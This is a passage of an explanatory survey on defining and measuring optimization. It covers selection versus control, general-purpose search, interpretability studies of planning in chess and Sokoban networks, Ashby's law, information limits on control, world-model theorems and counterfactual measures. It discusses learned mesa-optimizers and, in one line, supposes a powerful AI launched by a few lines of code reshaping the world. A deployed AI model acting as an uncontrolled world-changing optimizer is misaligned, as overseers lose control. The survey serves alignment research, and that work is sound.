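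Demski tried several ways to make the distinction between selection and control exact, but found exceptions to each. Selection usually gets an accurate score for any candidate, while control gets full feedback only when it is too late to use it. But many search algorithms work with noisy scores, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. In selection, trying one candidate usually doesn't change how good the others are. The same is true of a row of slot machines with fixed odds, yet Demski counts choosing between them as control, because the gambler wins or loses money on every try. A third option is that only the end result matters in selection, while every step matters in control. Natural selection doesn't fit this, since it works on organisms that have to survive throughout.

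Search becomes more like control as testing each candidate takes more resources. If tests take no resources, a program can check every candidate and output the best. As tests take more, it has to choose more carefully which candidates to try. If it can't run any tests, it has to produce one good answer without comparing alternatives, which is pure control.

Demski came to suspect that selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. Hubinger's co-author agreed, and compared them to the mesa-objective, which the network's internal search uses, and the behavioural objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*, a glossary of the paper's terms, defines the behavioural objective as what a system appears to be optimizing for.

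### Search inside control, and control inside search

A chess program needs both kinds of analysis. It controls the game, because it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by selecting among many possible continuations. A system's performance at selection and control can differ. A route planner that finds the best of 1,024 routes on its map scores 10 bits as a selector, but it does badly as a controller if that route crosses a bridge that closed yesterday and the driver arrives late.

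Demski also sees a control problem within search, because a search algorithm has to choose which candidate to test next and can't recover the time it spends on a bad one. Some algorithms model how good the untested candidates are likely to be, and could search within that model for the next one to test.

Wentworth instead distinguishes searching a map from searching the territory. In his example, someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that doesn't exceed a reference weight. They can search the territory by using a balance to compare each rock with the reference weight and, if it isn't too heavy, with the best rock so far. Or they can search a map by weighing every rock, entering the masses in a spreadsheet and running the same procedure on the numbers.

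A map has the advantage that people can make it before they know the task and then reuse it. With 1,000 rocks, the balance takes up to about 2,000 comparisons for each reference weight, or 20,000 for ten. The spreadsheet takes 1,000 weighings for the rocks and ten for the reference weights. But a map adds sources of error, such as a badly calibrated scale or a missing label. The balance only has to work correctly, and many feedback controllers similarly work well even with an inaccurate model of what they control.

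Wentworth groups his examples of searching the territory with control. But the search with the balance is selection by Demski's criteria, because it compares the candidates one by one and can go back to any of them. The two distinctions therefore classify some searches differently. Wentworth's is more useful for explaining how a system can pursue new goals. However, a commenter pointed out that a spreadsheet of masses doesn't help find the most beautiful rock, so whoever makes a map has to guess what information later tasks will need.

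### One procedure for many goals

Wentworth calls a search general-purpose if it can take any goal from a wide range and return a plan that achieves it. He has in mind a search that builds a plan in steps, rather than one that generates complete plans at random and discards the bad ones. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store usually starts with the tightest constraint, perhaps a full calendar. They find a free hour, pick a store near where they will be, and leave details such as the exact route until later. Each choice rules out a huge number of plans they never have to consider.

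A general way to produce heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a search, is to ignore most of the problem's constraints at first. For example, a route planner can ignore the roads and use the straight-line distance to the destination. This is never longer than the distance by road, so adding it to the distance already driven gives a lower limit on the length of the whole route. The A* algorithm always extends the partial route with the lowest limit.

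Suppose a driver in town A can take roads to B (5 km), C (7 km) and E (5 km). Further roads connect B to D (6 km), C to D (9 km) and E to F (7 km). The lower limits, in kilometres, depend on the destination:

| First town | Driven so far | Straight line to D | Limit for D | Straight line to F | Limit for F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 15 | 14.4 | 21.4 |
| E | 5 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 10 |

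If the destination is D, the planner extends the route through B and reaches D after 11 km. No route through C or E can be shorter than 15 km, so the planner ignores those routes. If the destination is F, the same procedure finds a 12 km route through E. If the road from B to D closes, the planner moves on to C, which has the next-lowest limit, and reaches D after 16 km.

A lookup table can behave identically to the planner as long as the destination is D and the roads stay open. It needs five entries, one for each other town, such as "from A, go to B". But it sends the driver to D even when the driver wants to go to F. A table for every starting point and destination needs 30 entries, and one that also covers every combination of open and closed roads needs 64 times as many, or 1,920. The planner needs only the list of roads and the positions of the towns.

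The planner is therefore retargetable in Flint's sense, and it can also retarget itself to solve subproblems. When planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, it can use the same procedure to find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. Wentworth adds that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance is useful for planning almost any road trip, but not for moderating an online debate.

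### Does competence imply search?

Success at one goal is poor evidence of search, because a lookup table may do just as well, but a table that handled many goals would have to be enormous, so success at many seems like better evidence. Wentworth argues that training favours compact solutions. When a solution needs fewer parameters, the remaining parameters can vary more without spoiling it, so more settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one. This argument favours search, because a single search procedure that handles many goals and its own subproblems is very compact.

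Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* conjectures that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one. Wentworth described his version in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) and offered a bounty for progress. In Altair's version, the structure consists of a model of the world, a part that plans, and a representation of what the agent values.

Altair's approach is to run every possible policy (a rule for choosing actions from past observations) in a wide range of environments, then keep those that are within δ of ideal performance after t steps and have descriptions no longer than n. Suppose each policy has a degree of agent structure between 0 and 1. He hopes to prove that every remaining policy has a degree of at least 1 − ε(t, δ, n), where ε shrinks towards zero as the runs get longer and performance approaches the ideal. The length limit excludes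 lookup tables, which need a row for every possible history of observations. With one yes-or-no observation per step, 20 steps allow 2²⁰ histories, or about a million.

This is not yet a theorem, because nobody has defined the degree of agent structure. The result also depends on which environments the test includes. In mazes without loops, following the left-hand wall always leads to the exit, so a policy with no map or plan is competent in all of them. Altair therefore wants a more varied set of environments, but how varied it must be is part of the open problem.

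Proving the conjecture also wouldn't show that a policy could accept a different goal, as general-purpose search can. Altair's formal version varies the environment but keeps the standard of performance fixed, so a policy could meet that standard everywhere by planning for one built-in goal. Wentworth's point about subproblems partly addresses this, since a planner that sets itself many subgoals needs a procedure that accepts many goals. But the subgoals may all be of one kind, such as places to reach.

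Demski also doubts that competent systems have to search. A guided missile could have a model of the world and an explicit target but calculate its course from a formula. Such a controller could be quite simple. Hubinger's co-author replied that this seems less plausible for a missile that also has to identify a good target and evade countermeasures. Neither claimed to know how sophisticated a system can become without search. *Searching for Search* adds that the concept of search becomes unclear beyond the standard examples, which makes it hard to know what to look for in a neural network.

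Dovetail thinks either answer would be useful. If the conjecture is mostly true, people could tell from a system's behaviour alone that it is at least somewhat agentic. If it is false, there can be reliable, widely competent systems that aren't agents, and Dovetail expects such systems to be less dangerous.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have started to look for search inside trained networks. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) examines the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without the conventional search program that normally runs alongside it. The paper reports that, in positions that are hard to judge without thinking ahead, information about the squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of its next move.

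*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. This behavior varies greatly with the position.

But internal look-ahead doesn't guarantee good moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network solves partway through its calculation and then gets wrong. It attributes the errors to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. So finding a search inside a system isn't enough to establish what the system will do.

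### Plans in a Sokoban network

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards, without being given a planning algorithm or a model of how moves change the board.

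The experimenters trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. For each square, a probe received 32 numbers from that activity and predicted whether a box would later leave the square and, if so, in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own movements. Both kinds did far better than similar probes that received only the board, so the network itself had worked out much of the plan. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate, as expected of a search that needs time.

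A powerful probe might do some of the planning itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to limit this risk by decoding a ten-step plan all at once, because a probe that decoded one action at a time could use its earlier predictions to make the later ones fit.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the plans affect behaviour. They designed levels with a short and a long route, and altered the network's activity to favour the long one. When the route was one the agent itself walks, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered. For routes along which it pushes a box, the figure was 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% of cases for the agent's routes and 4% to 32% for the boxes.

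*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a network of the same type makes its plans. The network stores its plans in channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board. A high number on a square in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. The researchers identified 59 channels that hold paths and 37 that don't. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels. Erasing only 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%.

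The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can take over. If two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers increased the path-extending weights by 40%.

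Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The network builds candidate paths and discards bad ones, so it clearly meets the 2019 definition's search requirement. Whether it explicitly represents an objective is less clear. The researchers liken a path's strength to an estimate of its value, but path strengths don't include the penalty that training applied to every step. Shorter routes usually win because they are the first to connect a box to a target. The preference for short routes is therefore built into how the search runs rather than into a score used to evaluate paths.

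### Can anyone change the goal?

The Sokoban network is retargetable in a narrow sense. It plans new routes if someone moves the target squares, and it can plan on boards with extra boxes and targets, but its goal is always to get boxes onto targets. The interventions changed which route it took, and the larger board changed how far it had to plan. Neither experiment gave it another kind of goal, such as keeping boxes away from the targets.

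Language models can be given a much wider range of goals, but it is less certain that they search. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) compares small models trained on movements through grids. A model trained on random exploration combined its past moves into an internal state, and by the eighth layer it no longer needed the record of individual moves. Models trained to produce shortest paths kept relying on that record and showed no sign of a stable internal map. Training a model to plan routes therefore doesn't guarantee that it will learn the reusable map we would expect from Wentworth's argument.

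*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for a language model's goal and finds that the model repeatedly infers it from the preceding text instead of carrying one stored version forward. Intervening where the model does this changes its course of action. This is closer to retargeting than the Sokoban experiments are, because the intervention acts on the goal rather than on a route. But a model could follow such a goal without comparing alternatives, so the result is evidence of a replaceable goal, not of general-purpose search.

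## Optimization as regulation limited by information

In cybernetics, optimizing means regulating, or keeping outcomes within a narrow range despite disturbances. A thermostat does this without searching for anything, but it can't hold a room at 20 °C unless something in it changes when the room gets colder. Ashby had living things in mind, since an animal survives only while variables such as its temperature stay within limits. On this view, the strength of a system's optimization is how much of the disturbances' effect it removes, which depends partly on how much information it has about them.

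### The law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby derived a limit on regulation from a game. The disturbance picks a row of a table, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell in that row and column gives the outcome. *Ashby Ch 11*, a retelling of his chapter, shows a table with three rows, three columns and three outcomes, in which every outcome appears once in each row. The regulator can therefore always get any outcome it chooses, so a perfect regulator also controls which outcome occurs.

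Regulation gets harder when there are more disturbances than responses. Suppose a current carries a ferry 1 to 9 metres downstream of its berth, and the pilot can correct by steering 0, 3 or 6 metres upstream. The table gives the ferry's final distance downstream of the berth in metres, with negative numbers for positions upstream.

| Drift | Steer 0 m | Steer 3 m | Steer 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −5 |
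| 2 | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

A pilot who steers 0 metres against the three smallest drifts, 3 metres against the next three and 6 metres against the three largest always ends up 1, 2 or 3 metres downstream. No strategy can leave fewer than three outcomes. With nine disturbances and three responses, the pilot must use at least one response against three or more disturbances. No number repeats within a column, so those disturbances lead to at least three different outcomes.

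In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities, often on a logarithmic scale. The ferry's disturbances have a variety of log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits and the pilot's responses have log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, so at least 1.58 bits remain in the outcomes.

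The law requires that no outcome repeats within a column. If the berth has a funnel that guides any ferry arriving 1 to 3 metres downstream into the same position, the three remaining outcomes become one. *The Law of Requisite Variety* covers such cases by subtracting a further term, K, for passive buffering: V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V is variety, E the outcomes, D the disturbances and R the responses. For the funnel, K is 1.58 bits, which lowers the limit to zero.

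Variety also doesn't measure how good the outcomes are. If the pilot's options were 2, 5 and 8 metres instead, the ferry would always end up within 1 metre of its berth. There would still be three outcomes, but each would be at least as good as the best of the original three.

The law has a more informative version in terms of entropy. If no outcome repeats within a column, anyone who knows the response can work out the disturbance from the outcome. This gives

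H(E) ≥ H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R).

The first step holds because learning the response can't increase the average uncertainty about the outcome. Since I(D;R) is never more than H(R), the outcome's entropy is also at least H(D) − H(R), which is the counterpart of Ashby's counting rule. The limit with I(D;R) is stricter, because a large repertoire of responses helps only if the regulator can match them to the disturbances. In thick fog, a pilot who picks one of the three corrections at random has as much variety as before, but the choice contains no information about the drift. If the nine drifts are equally likely, the ferry's final position therefore has an entropy of at least 3.17 bits.

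In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), Ashby related his law to a similar result about communication, Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove.

### Control with and without a sensor

The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), extended this kind of limit to actions that can merge different states, as the funnel does. They compared closed-loop control, in which the action depends on the state of the system, with open-loop control, in which it doesn't. Open-loop control is blind, although a blind controller may know how likely each state is. Let X be the state before the action, X′ the state afterwards and C the controller's choice of action. The theorem is

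H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C),

where ΔH_blind is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind action could achieve. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), specifies that this maximum covers every possible starting distribution, not just the actual one.

The proof treats an informed controller as a collection of blind ones. Some uncertainty about the state remains after the controller chooses action c. Carrying out c has the same effect as a blind action on a system that started with that uncertainty, so it removes at most ΔH_blind bits. The final state's entropy given the action is therefore at least H(X|C) − ΔH_blind bits on average, and its entropy when the action is unknown is at least as large. Since H(X|C) = H(X) − I(X;C), the theorem follows.

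A simple example is a memory cell that holds 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its entropy is 1 bit. Suppose the controller can only flip the cell or leave it alone. Neither action reduces the uncertainty when the controller is blind, so ΔH_blind is zero. With a perfect sensor, the controller can flip every 0 and leave every 1, so the cell always ends up as 1. This removes 1 bit of entropy and uses 1 bit of information. If the controller could also set the cell to 1 directly, it could do so every time and remove the same bit of entropy with no information about the cell's state.

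A sensor that misreads a bit one time in four provides about 0.19 bits of information about it. A controller that can only flip the bit or leave it, and always acts on the sensor's reading, produces a 1 three times in four. This reduces the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.81 bits, and the reduction of 0.19 bits is the most that the theorem allows.

But a controller can waste information. Suppose the cell already holds 1 nine times in ten, and the sensor is wrong one time in ten. The sensor provides about 0.21 bits, but a controller that always acts on its reading still produces a 1 only nine times in ten, no better than leaving the cell alone. Touchette and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as its extra entropy reduction over blind control, divided by the information it gathers. The efficiency is 1 in the example with equal probabilities and 0 in this one.

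ΔH_blind can be negative. In chaotic systems, small uncertainties grow, so a controller needs information just to keep the entropy from rising. Touchette and Lloyd studied the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with rx(1 − x). At r = 3.7825, uncertainty in x grows on average by a factor of about 1.5 (0.59 bits) per step. A controller that holds x steady by slightly adjusting r therefore needs at least 0.59 bits per step. To keep x within an interval of width 0.01, it must measure x to within about 0.0066. In simulations with around 10,000 trajectories, a controller with a coarse but otherwise accurate sensor came close to this kind of limit, while one with random noise in its sensor did clearly worse.

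*Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) shows that when a controller measures a system repeatedly, only the new information in each measurement reduces entropy. Adding up the information in each measurement separately therefore overstates the reduction when the measurements are correlated. For example, two thermometer readings taken within one second give the controller little more information than one.

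### How much one bit can achieve

According to Touchette and Lloyd's summary of their theorem, one bit of information can improve on blind control by at most one bit. This is true only if blind control starts from the most favourable distribution. If it starts from the actual distribution, one bit of information can give a much larger improvement.

Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of 2²¹ trays, half on the left of a hall and half on the right. One lever moves the ball to tray 1 if it is on the left, another does so if it is on the right, and a person may pull only one of them, once. Pulling a lever blindly moves the ball to tray 1 half the time and removes about 10 of the 21 bits of entropy. Someone who knows which side the ball is on can always send it to tray 1, which removes all 21 bits. One bit of information therefore lets the person remove about 11 more bits of entropy.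 The theorem still holds, because a blind controller could remove about 20 bits if the ball always started on the left, and 20 + 1 = 21.

The improvement looks more reasonable when measured as a change in the probability of success. Blind action gets the ball into tray 1 half the time and informed action always does, so the probability doubles, which is a gain of one bit. More generally, if the best blind action reaches any given target set with probability b, reaching it every time takes at least log₂(1/b) bits of information.

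The reason is that I(X;C) is the KL divergence between two distributions of states and actions. One is the actual distribution, and in the other the actions have the same frequencies but ignore the state. Looking only at whether the system reached its target can't increase this divergence. Success is certain under the first distribution and has a probability of at most b under the second, which gives log₂(1/b). For a success rate s between b and 1, the minimum is

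s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b)).

With b = 0.5 and s = 0.9, this is 0.53 bits.

This gives Yudkowsky's measure a useful baseline, which is the result the best blind action would achieve. Against this baseline, the lever controller scores 1 bit instead of 21, just as choosing the perfect-world button scored 1 bit instead of 100. A bottle cap needs no information about where the water molecules are, so its enormous reduction in entropy is entirely blind. In a well-insulated house, some of a thermostat's success comes from the insulation. To measure how well a controller uses what it senses, we have to subtract the blind part, although that part still matters if the only goal is a warm house.

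Targets also matter because a controller can reduce entropy and still produce the wrong outcome. Touchette and Lloyd point out that a sensor that is always wrong provides as much information as one that is always right. If the controller of the memory cell treats the wrong readings as correct, it leaves every 0 alone and flips every 1. The cell always ends up as 0 instead of the intended 1, yet the controller removes the full bit of entropy with an efficiency of 1. Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control and accept that other goals may require other quantities. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a broader class of convex cost functions.

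### The good regulator theorem

If regulating a system takes information about it, a good regulator may also need a model of it. Roger Conant and Ashby claimed so in the title of a 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Many writers treat this as an established result. For example, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that effective regulation requires an internal model, but denies that one is enough for consciousness.

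As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states it, the theorem itself proves only that the simplest regulator among those that minimize the entropy of the outcome must be a homomorphic image of the system. Each state of the system therefore corresponds to one response, although several states may share a response.

If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the response that leads to the more common of the two. A regulator that minimizes this entropy therefore produces only one outcome from each state. If two responses lead to that outcome, choosing between them at random is unnecessary, so the simplest regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

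The word "every" in the title is therefore wrong. A ferry pilot who tosses a coin to choose between two identical ropes may be a perfect regulator, but the pilot's responses are not a function of the ferry's position. The word "model" is also misleading, because the function can be constant. A controller that sets a memory cell to 1 whatever its current state is optimal and as simple as possible, so by the theorem's standard it is a model of the cell, even though it contains no information about what the cell held.

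The theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove a more general version that covers every successful regulator, including those that only partly observe their surroundings. An outside observer can interpret any system that can perform a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from what it senses. But the beliefs may be trivial, and the model is part of the observer's interpretation rather than a property of the system alone. Because the theorem covers every successful regulator, it can't distinguish one that has learned about its environment from one that succeeds without observing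 it.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) takes a different approach and models both the world and the regulator as deterministic computer programs that exchange data.

### What an agent with many goals must know

The controller that sets the memory cell to 1 fails if the goal is to set it to 0. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result, that any agent that succeeds at a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned how its environment works.

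In their setting, the environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which state it is in. Each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the maximum failure rate.

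The proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a door sticks 30% of the time. Experimenters give a robot the goal of finding the door stuck either at most r times or more than r times in 100 attempts, and it has to commit to one of these at the start. If r is 10, an ideal robot commits to "more than 10". As r increases, it switches to "at most r" when r reaches 30, the median number of times the door sticks. The switching point therefore shows that the door sticks about 30% of the time. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

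If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then for n greater than 1,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.09. With n = 10,001, it is at most 0.009. Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could must encode accurate probabilities if it can handle long enough sequences of subgoals. However, the relative error can be large for rare transitions, so an agent may know little about them.

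An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need such a model. It only needs to know which action is most likely to work, and many different sets of transition probabilities make the same action best. Richens and colleagues prove that even the agent's perfect behaviour therefore reveals nothing definite about those probabilities.

The requirement to do reasonably well on every goal is demanding, so the researchers also tested agents that didn't meet it, training them in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the extraction method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error was smaller when the agents could handle longer sequences. The theorem's conclusion may therefore hold more widely than its assumptions, although a 20-state environment is weak evidence about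 anything as complicated as a city.

This result is much stronger than the good regulator theorem because it concerns the environment's actual dynamics and excludes constant responses. But it shows only that someone could extract a model from the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses the model to plan, so a sufficiently large lookup table would also satisfy the theorem. Of the three parts in Altair's account of agent structure, the theorem supports the model of the world but not the planner or the representation of values.

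It also doesn't show that the agent understands causes. If two things in the environment always change together, such as a lamp and its reflection, an agent can predict both and achieve its goals without knowing which one produces the other. Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) had already shown that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in the environment itself must learn a causal model. Coping with new environments therefore requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

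The 2025 proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents whose choices are partly random.

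## Optimization as the difference a system makes

Comparing an informed controller with a blind one isolates what the controller's information contributes. More broadly, we can compare what happens with a system to what would happen without it, and count the difference as the system's optimization. Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* treats this counterfactual optimization separately from robustness and uses it to describe bottle caps as optimizers.

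### Two distributions and a replacement

A counterfactual measure requires deciding where the system ends, what replaces it, and which outcome to compare at what time. These choices give two distributions over outcomes, q with the system and p without it. The measure compares them, for example by the KL divergence of q from p or by the difference in expected utility.

Suppose three nights in four are cold and the rest are mild. A room is comfortable if the heater runs on cold nights and stays off on mild ones. A working thermostat keeps the room comfortable every night, so the divergence is log₂(1/b), where b is the probability that the room is comfortable without the thermostat.

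| What takes the thermostat's place | Chance of comfort | Thermostat's score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A heater that is always off | 1/4 | 2.00 |
| A coin toss every night | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| The same thermostat, reading the temperature of a random earlier night | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| A heater that is always on | 3/4 | 0.42 |

"Without the thermostat" could mean that the heater stays off all winter, that it runs every night, or that the thermostat is given an old reading. Installing the thermostat gains 2 bits over a heater that stays off, but only 0.42 bits over one that runs every night. Giving the thermostat an old reading leaves the device intact and removes only the match between its reading and tonight's weather.

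### The liver

Filan's liver is a hard case for any measure based on removal. If it stopped working, he would die and earn nothing. Given the rest of his body, it is hard to imagine anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. By this standard, the liver is an excellent optimizer of his bank balance, but it actually breaks down waste products, makes proteins and helps with digestion.

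One reply was that the liver is a product of an optimizer, and the test only needs to identify such products. Filan answered that the Earth's crust would then seem to be the product of something that optimizes for the number of Holiday Inns.

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint counts the person and the economy together as an optimizing system. He says the question of whether the person's liver is the part that does the optimizing "does not in general have an answer". He treats a tree's DNA the same way.

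Flint is right that no single part produces the result alone, but experiments can still distinguish parts that respond to information about the result from parts that are only necessary for it. If someone hides a person's bank statements, that person may make different decisions about work, but their liver will function as before.

### Cutting off information

In 2018, Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, then at the Santa Fe Institute, turned this kind of experiment into a measure. They consider a system X and its environment Y, whose states are correlated at the start. Scrambling replaces the joint distribution p(x, y) with the product p(x)p(y). This leaves each side's own distribution unchanged but destroys everything that either reveals about the other. Both versions then run until a later time τ, and the value of the information is

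V(actual) − V(scrambled), where V = −H(X_τ).

V stands for viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use low entropy as a sign of survival because a living body can take far fewer forms than its decayed remains.

Suppose a squirrel remembers which of four trees holds its nuts (2 bits) and which of eight stones is nearest the stream (3 bits). It survives the winter only if it goes to the right tree first. Scrambling both memories lowers its chance of survival from 1 to 1/4, but scrambling only the memory of the stones makes no difference. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define semantic information as the smallest amount of information that preserves full viability, which here is 2 of the squirrel's 5 bits.

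The scrambling test needs a target from outside the test. With survival as the target, a rock scores zero because it persists whether or not its state matches its surroundings. Information that leads a bee to sting an intruder and die has negative value. If the target is a high bank balance, the liver scores zero for information about the account because it has no such information.

J. Bostock used a similar cut to look for a definition of optimization that needs no "null" action. His first example is a room that can be hot, warm or cold, with a thermostat set to off, low or high. The thermostat starts correctly matched to the room, and the three matched pairs are equally likely. After one step the room is always warm, and the entropy of the room and thermostat together is 1.58 bits. If the match is scrambled before the step, the entropy afterward is 2.73 bits. The thermostat's optimizing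 strength is the difference, about 1.1 bits.

A smarter thermostat, which resets itself just before the temperature changes, scores 2.2 bits but controls the room no better. With either device, the room is always warm when the thermostat is matched, and equally likely to be hot, warm or cold after scrambling. The extra score comes entirely from reduced uncertainty about the smarter device's own setting.

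Scrambling also adds 1.58 bits of entropy before either thermostat acts. Bostock later subtracted this initial difference, which gives the smarter thermostat a score of 0.61 bits and the ordinary one −0.44, even though the ordinary one always makes the room warm.

His final version compares individual histories and needs no probabilities. Let w be the actual temperature of the room at some later time. Let x be the temperature at that time if the room had started slightly warmer and the thermostat had responded. Let y be the temperature after the same change if the thermostat had instead repeated its original actions. The score is

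−ln[(x − w)/(y − w)].

The measure is positive when the thermostat's response shrinks the effect of the change. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit, equal to about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the thermostat removes 1% of the excess temperature it last measured at each step. A room that starts 1 °C warmer is 0.37 °C warmer after 100 steps. If the thermostat had instead repeated the actions it took without the added warmth, the room would still be 1 °C warmer, so the score is about 1 nat. Doubling the correction to 2% roughly doubles the score.

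The measure is less suitable for a heater with limited power. While the heater runs at full power, making the room slightly warmer doesn't change its output, so the score is zero. A heater that brings a freezing house up to 20 °C therefore scores above zero only once the temperature is near the target. Bostock's measure captures how a heater corrects small temperature differences, which is only part of what people want from it.

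### Effects at a distance

If any target is allowed, anyone can claim that a rock optimizes its own actions, because it always does exactly what it does. Wentworth therefore requires the target to be far from the system, with many layers of cause and effect in between. Someone planning a party can influence an event weeks away, but a rock thrown into a room leaves most of the room unchanged.

He also proved that the number of bits of optimization can't increase with distance. Let M₀ be the system's direct outputs, and let M₁, M₂ and so on be successive layers of the world. If Qᵢ is the distribution of layer i with the optimizer and Pᵢ is its distribution in the reference case, then

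KL(Qᵢ₊₁‖Pᵢ₊₁) ≤ KL(Qᵢ‖Pᵢ).

The proof calculates the joint divergence of two neighbouring layers, Mᵢ and Mᵢ₊₁, in two ways. If we start from the earlier layer, the joint divergence is KL(Qᵢ‖Pᵢ), because Mᵢ₊₁ follows from Mᵢ by the same rule under P and Q and so adds nothing. If we start from the later layer, it is KL(Qᵢ₊₁‖Pᵢ₊₁) plus a term that can't be negative. Therefore KL(Qᵢ₊₁‖Pᵢ₊₁) ≤ KL(Qᵢ‖Pᵢ).

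Suppose a keypad has eight keys, and the reference case is a random press. Always choosing one particular key is 3 bits of optimization. Suppose that key and three others unlock a gate. A random press would unlock the gate half the time, so unlocking it is only 1 bit. If a dog escapes four times in five when the gate is unlocked and never otherwise, the effect on the dog is 0.48 bits.

One reader applied the theorem to a video game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second, so in an hour the player can't guarantee any event whose probability under random input is below 1 in 2^36,000,000. But another reader pointed out that a game without a player normally receives no input. If the reference is no input, pressing any key has infinite divergence and the theorem sets no limit.

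The theorem holds even in an apparent counterexample, where a few lines of code start a powerful AI that changes the whole world. Random typing has a small probability of producing those lines, and therefore the same small probability of starting the AI. Wentworth added that the sender would need more bits to choose the AI's goal.

### Behaviour that a goal predicts

Wentworth's bits measure how far actions depart from a reference, but not whether the actions serve a goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than chance does. They take the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

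Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese on the left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time. To avoid assuming that the mouse is perfect, MEG considers every level of success it could have and takes the most random behaviour that achieves each level. For a single decision, these behaviours have the form

π_β(d|s) ∝ exp(β × E[U|d,s]),

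where s is the situation, d is an option and U is the utility. When β is zero the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes more likely. With n options, the score of the mouse's actual behaviour π is

MEG = the maximum over β of E_π[log π_β(d|s) − log(1/n)].

The best prediction gives the mouse an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese. This improves on a random guess by 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. For a single decision, MEG is the reversed form of Garrabrant's measure with random choice as the baseline.

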